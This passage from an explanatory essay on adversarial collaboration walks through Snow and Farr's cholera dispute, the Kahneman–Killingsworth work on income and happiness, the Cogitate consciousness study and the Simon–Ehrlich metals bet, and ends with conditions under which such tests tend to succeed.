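Snow realised that south London's water supply could be used to test whether cholera spread through air or water. In 1852 the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still took its water at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so in parts of south London their pipes ran down the same streets and next-door neighbours often had different suppliers. If the air of a neighbourhood caused cholera, both companies' customers there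 should have died at similar rates. If water caused it, the deaths should have been concentrated in the houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied.

When cholera returned in 1854, Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied water to each house with a fatal case. Many residents didn't know, so he tested their water for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained about 40 times as much salt as Lambeth's. Fondation Mérieux's *History of epidemiology* reproduces his results for the first seven weeks.

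| Water company | Houses | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

These famous figures cover all the customers of each company, including those in districts that only one company served, though people often present them as the comparison between neighbours. Snow knew how many people had died in the shared districts but not how many houses each company supplied there, as Edmund Parkes noticed when he reviewed the book. The companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and quality of housing, and these differences could still explain some of the gap between the two companies' figures.

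Snow obtained figures for the shared districts in 1856 and published the right comparison in *Cholera and the Water Supply*. Across 21 sub-districts, most of which both companies served, the death rate was 47.2 per 10,000 among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 6.8 among Lambeth's. An official inquiry led by John Simon found a smaller difference over the whole epidemic, 125 against 37. Snow replied that the inquiry had matched addresses from lists instead of visiting the houses. About six times as many people had died in Southwark and Vauxhall's houses, so five out of every six mistakes would wrongly move a death to Lambeth. This explains the smaller gap well, and even the official figures showed a large effect. *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (Coleman, 2020) also defends Snow's analysis against a more recent claim that it contained conceptual mistakes.

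### What still divided Farr and Snow

Most doctors were still unconvinced, and Eyler shows that they had reasons. Parkes recalled that in 1832 people had swallowed cholera patients' discharges without falling ill, and that women who washed patients' clothes had not been especially affected. Snow's insistence that cholera never spread through the air also put doctors off. They could accept that dirty water made cholera worse without accepting that it carried the cause.

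Farr took this view. He accepted that the water in south London had made a great difference, but thought it could have done so by giving off vapours from taps, cisterns and drains, which people then breathed at home. He could therefore keep the air theory by supposing that the bad air was indoors. The comparison between neighbours had tested whether the air of a whole district was to blame, but not whether people had to swallow the water to fall ill.

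If Farr and Snow had written down in advance what each result would mean, they might have noticed this gap. They could have looked for households that had the same water but boiled what they drank. Boiling would have protected people if they caught cholera by drinking, but would have done little about vapours from the cistern. Farr's report on the 1849 epidemic, which Michigan State University reprints in *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, mentions a man in Calcutta who thought boiled water had kept his household healthy.

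Farr changed his mind after the epidemic of 1866, by which time Snow was dead. The deaths were concentrated in the part of east London that one company supplied with water. Luckin (1977), in *The Final Catastrophe*, gives a rate of 116 per 10,000 in Stepney, in the east, and 6 in Bermondsey, south of the river. In 1854, about 176 in every 10,000 people in Bermondsey had died while the district was drinking Southwark and Vauxhall's water from Battersea. Bermondsey was still as low-lying in 1866, but the law had since required Southwark and Vauxhall to stop using that part of the river.

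The East London Company's engineer told *The Times* that the company had not supplied a drop of unfiltered water for years. Farr pressed for an investigation, and the engineer eventually admitted that his staff had used unfiltered water when demand was high. It came from a reservoir that sewage had got into. Deaths were highest among the people who received this water, and fell suddenly after the company changed its supply. Farr concluded that air, sewer vapour and personal contact together had caused no more than about 5 deaths per 10,000 people in London, and that water explained the rest of the pattern.

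Even this did not strictly rule out vapours from dirty water. Eyler thinks Farr's views on disease in general had also changed. In the 1840s Farr had thought cholera was caused by a chemical produced by decay, but by 1866 Louis Pasteur and others had made it easier to believe in tiny particles that multiply inside patients. Most of London's medical officers still rejected the water theory. One critic noted that teetotallers who drank a lot of the company's water had stayed healthy, and thought blaming the gas supply would make as much sense.

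Farr never gave up his formula and kept adjusting it to fit later epidemics. He was right that there were fewer deaths on higher ground in 1849, but he mistakenly thought that such a regular pattern must reveal the cause.

### Income and happiness

A more recent dispute began with two results that seemed to contradict each other, but it ended much better. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used more than a million reports people made during their daily lives and found that average happiness rose just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

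Both papers measured income on a logarithmic scale, where going from $50,000 to $100,000 counts as the same step as going from $100,000 to $200,000. But they measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, while Killingsworth asked people how they felt at that moment and let them answer on a continuous scale.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. They reasoned that if income stops making a difference only for an unhappy minority, Killingsworth's data should show a plateau among the least happy people. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) reported a plateau only among the least happy 20%. For this group, Knowledge at Wharton explains, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For people in the middle it rose steadily, and for the happiest it rose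 faster above $100,000.

The yes-or-no questions hid this because of a ceiling effect. Most people already gave the happy answer, so they had no way to report becoming happier still. Suppose, for example, that everyone scoring above 50 on a happiness scale answers "yes" when asked if they were happy yesterday, and that the happier four fifths always score above 50, while the share of the least happy fifth who do so rises from 20% to 50% and then stays there.

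| Income | Average score, least happy fifth | Average score, everyone else | Average score, all | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40 | 70 | 64 | 84% |
| $100,000 | 50 | 75 | 70 | 90% |
| $200,000 | 50 | 82.5 | 76 | 90% |

The last column has a plateau, even though only a fifth of the people do. The questions can detect changes in unhappiness, but Kahneman and Deaton treated them as a measure of happiness in general. The average score hides the plateau at the bottom. It rises by 6 points each time income doubles, because the faster rise among happier people makes up for the lack of one among the least happy. Killingsworth and colleagues acknowledge that neither original paper anticipated that the shape of the distribution would change with income.

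More data of either kind would not have helped. The collaboration succeeded because each side's result helped reveal what the other's measure had missed. It was an imperfect test of the procedure, because the researchers reanalysed data that Killingsworth had already studied and, according to a note in the published paper, Deaton did not take part and should not be taken as endorsing the conclusions. The agreement also does not show that money makes people happier. Health could affect both income and happiness, and happier people may find it easier to earn more.

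### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium followed the procedure much more fully but had less success in ending its dispute. It tested two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Its supporters think areas towards the back of the brain have the right kind of connections.

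Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to design the experiments. They preregistered the predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for different lengths of time. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

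| | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what someone saw | Best at the back | At the front too | Both, but the front revealed only some features |
| While the picture stays on and when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back, but generally no second burst |
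| Which areas fall into step | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | Front and back, but no lasting link within the back |

Each theory got something right, but each also failed on a prediction that its own supporters had approved. *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the consortium's press release, said the results challenged core assumptions of both theories.

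IIT's supporters concluded that the results favoured them overall. Two of their three predictions had succeeded, and they thought the study confirmed that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting was necessary for consciousness. The study did not find the link they had predicted within the back of the brain, which was harder to explain. One possible reason is that surgeons place electrodes where patients need them, so there may have been too few in the right places to detect the link.

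GNWT's supporters could point out that the participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. The lasting activity at the back of the brain might be visual processing that would have gone on without awareness. The second burst may have been missing because people stopped paying attention to a picture once they had recognised it, and hardly noticed when it vanished.

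Duhem's problem remained even though the supporters had agreed on the predictions beforehand. When a prediction failed, they could still blame an assumption about electrodes or attention.

But other researchers can test these excuses, just as astronomers could look for Vulcan. They could use more electrodes at the back of the brain, or ask people to press a button when the picture disappears. The study therefore made progress, even though it did not settle the dispute between the theories.

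The consortium's first results did little to calm the argument. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point later in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The same results led to the end of a bet that the neuroscientist Christof Koch had made with Chalmers in 1998, that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports that Koch conceded, but the question of where in the brain to look for consciousness remained open.

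### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a famous bet on natural resources. Ehrlich expected population growth to make them scarcer, while Simon thought human ingenuity would make them more plentiful. Simon let Ehrlich choose the resources, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each metal. If the prices rose faster than inflation between September 1980 and September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they didn't, Ehrlich would. Adjusted for inflation, all five became cheaper, according to Voronoi, a website for charts. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

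The bet worked very well as a wager because Simon and Ehrlich had agreed on the metals, the dates and the sum, so nobody had to interpret anything at the end. But the result depended heavily on the dates. The Economist notes that commodity prices were at a cyclical peak in the late 1970s. The blog post *betting against* (2006) calculates the outcome for other periods. If the bet had run from 1955 to 1980, Simon would have owed Ehrlich $556.50 in 1990 dollars. If it had run from 1955 to 2005, Ehrlich would have owed Simon $182.31.

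Our World in Data repeated the exercise for each metal in each decade since 1900, and found that each man would have won some decades. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* covers every ten-year period that ended between 1903 and 2015, and Ehrlich would have won slightly more than half of them. The winner depends on the dates in longer bets too. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner calculates that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet that began in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

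Suppose metal prices fall in 60% of decades if Simon is right about resources and in 40% if Ehrlich is, which is a generous assumption about how informative the bet was. A fall then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would move someone from 50% to 60% confidence in Simon's view. So reasonable people could easily still disagree after the bet.

Prices also change for reasons that have little to do with scarcity. The price of tin collapsed in 1985 because an international agreement that had kept it high ran out of money. We can't tell from that whether the world is running out of tin. But copper, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, became cheaper because of a new way of extracting it, which is the kind of ingenuity Simon expected. To learn anything about scarcity from the bet, we have to look at why each price fell, which the terms of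 the bet didn't require.

Ehrlich and Simon couldn't agree on a better measure. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of fertile cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, such as how long people live, rather than on physical conditions. The exchange showed that they disagreed partly because they cared about different trends, and each could be right about his own.

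### When a test is likely to succeed

The most important condition is that getting from the measurement to an answer requires few assumptions. Killingsworth's data recorded how happy people said they were, which was also what the dispute was about. Getting from a metal's price to the future of humanity requires many more assumptions, and getting from brain activity to consciousness requires more than either side would like. When many assumptions are needed, people should agree on several measures that could go wrong in different ways. None of these should depend on the disputed theory being true, or the test will be circular.

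Both sides also need to trust the method before they know the answer. A positive control, which is an effect that everyone expects a working method to detect, can help. In a study like Cogitate's, the researchers could choose two areas at the back of the brain whose activity both sides expect to synchronize, and check that the electrodes detect this. If they do, having too few electrodes becomes a much weaker explanation for not finding the link that IIT predicts.

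An agreement is more useful if it covers disappointing and mixed results as well as clear ones. Farr and Snow had a clear result but had never discussed what would follow from it. The Cogitate researchers had discussed this at length, but a theory with three predictions can pass two and fail one. Researchers in that position could agree beforehand on which prediction matters most, or on how much a supporter's confidence should fall after each failure. Writing down their levels of confidence would make it harder to call a prediction essential before the experiment and minor afterwards.

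People may also find it easier to concede when part of their view survives. Kahneman could keep his plateau for the unhappy minority, and Killingsworth could keep his rise for most people. If only one of them could have been right, the loser would have had more reason to look for faults in the study. But nobody should design a test to produce a compromise, because sometimes one side is wrong, as Farr was when he blamed cholera on bad air.

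A few famous cases can't show how often adversarial collaborations succeed. The people who join them have already agreed to a test that could count against their views, and many others would refuse. A collaboration may still be useful if neither side changes the other's mind. For example, a neuroscientist who supports neither IIT nor GNWT can now look up which predictions each side made and which of them failed.
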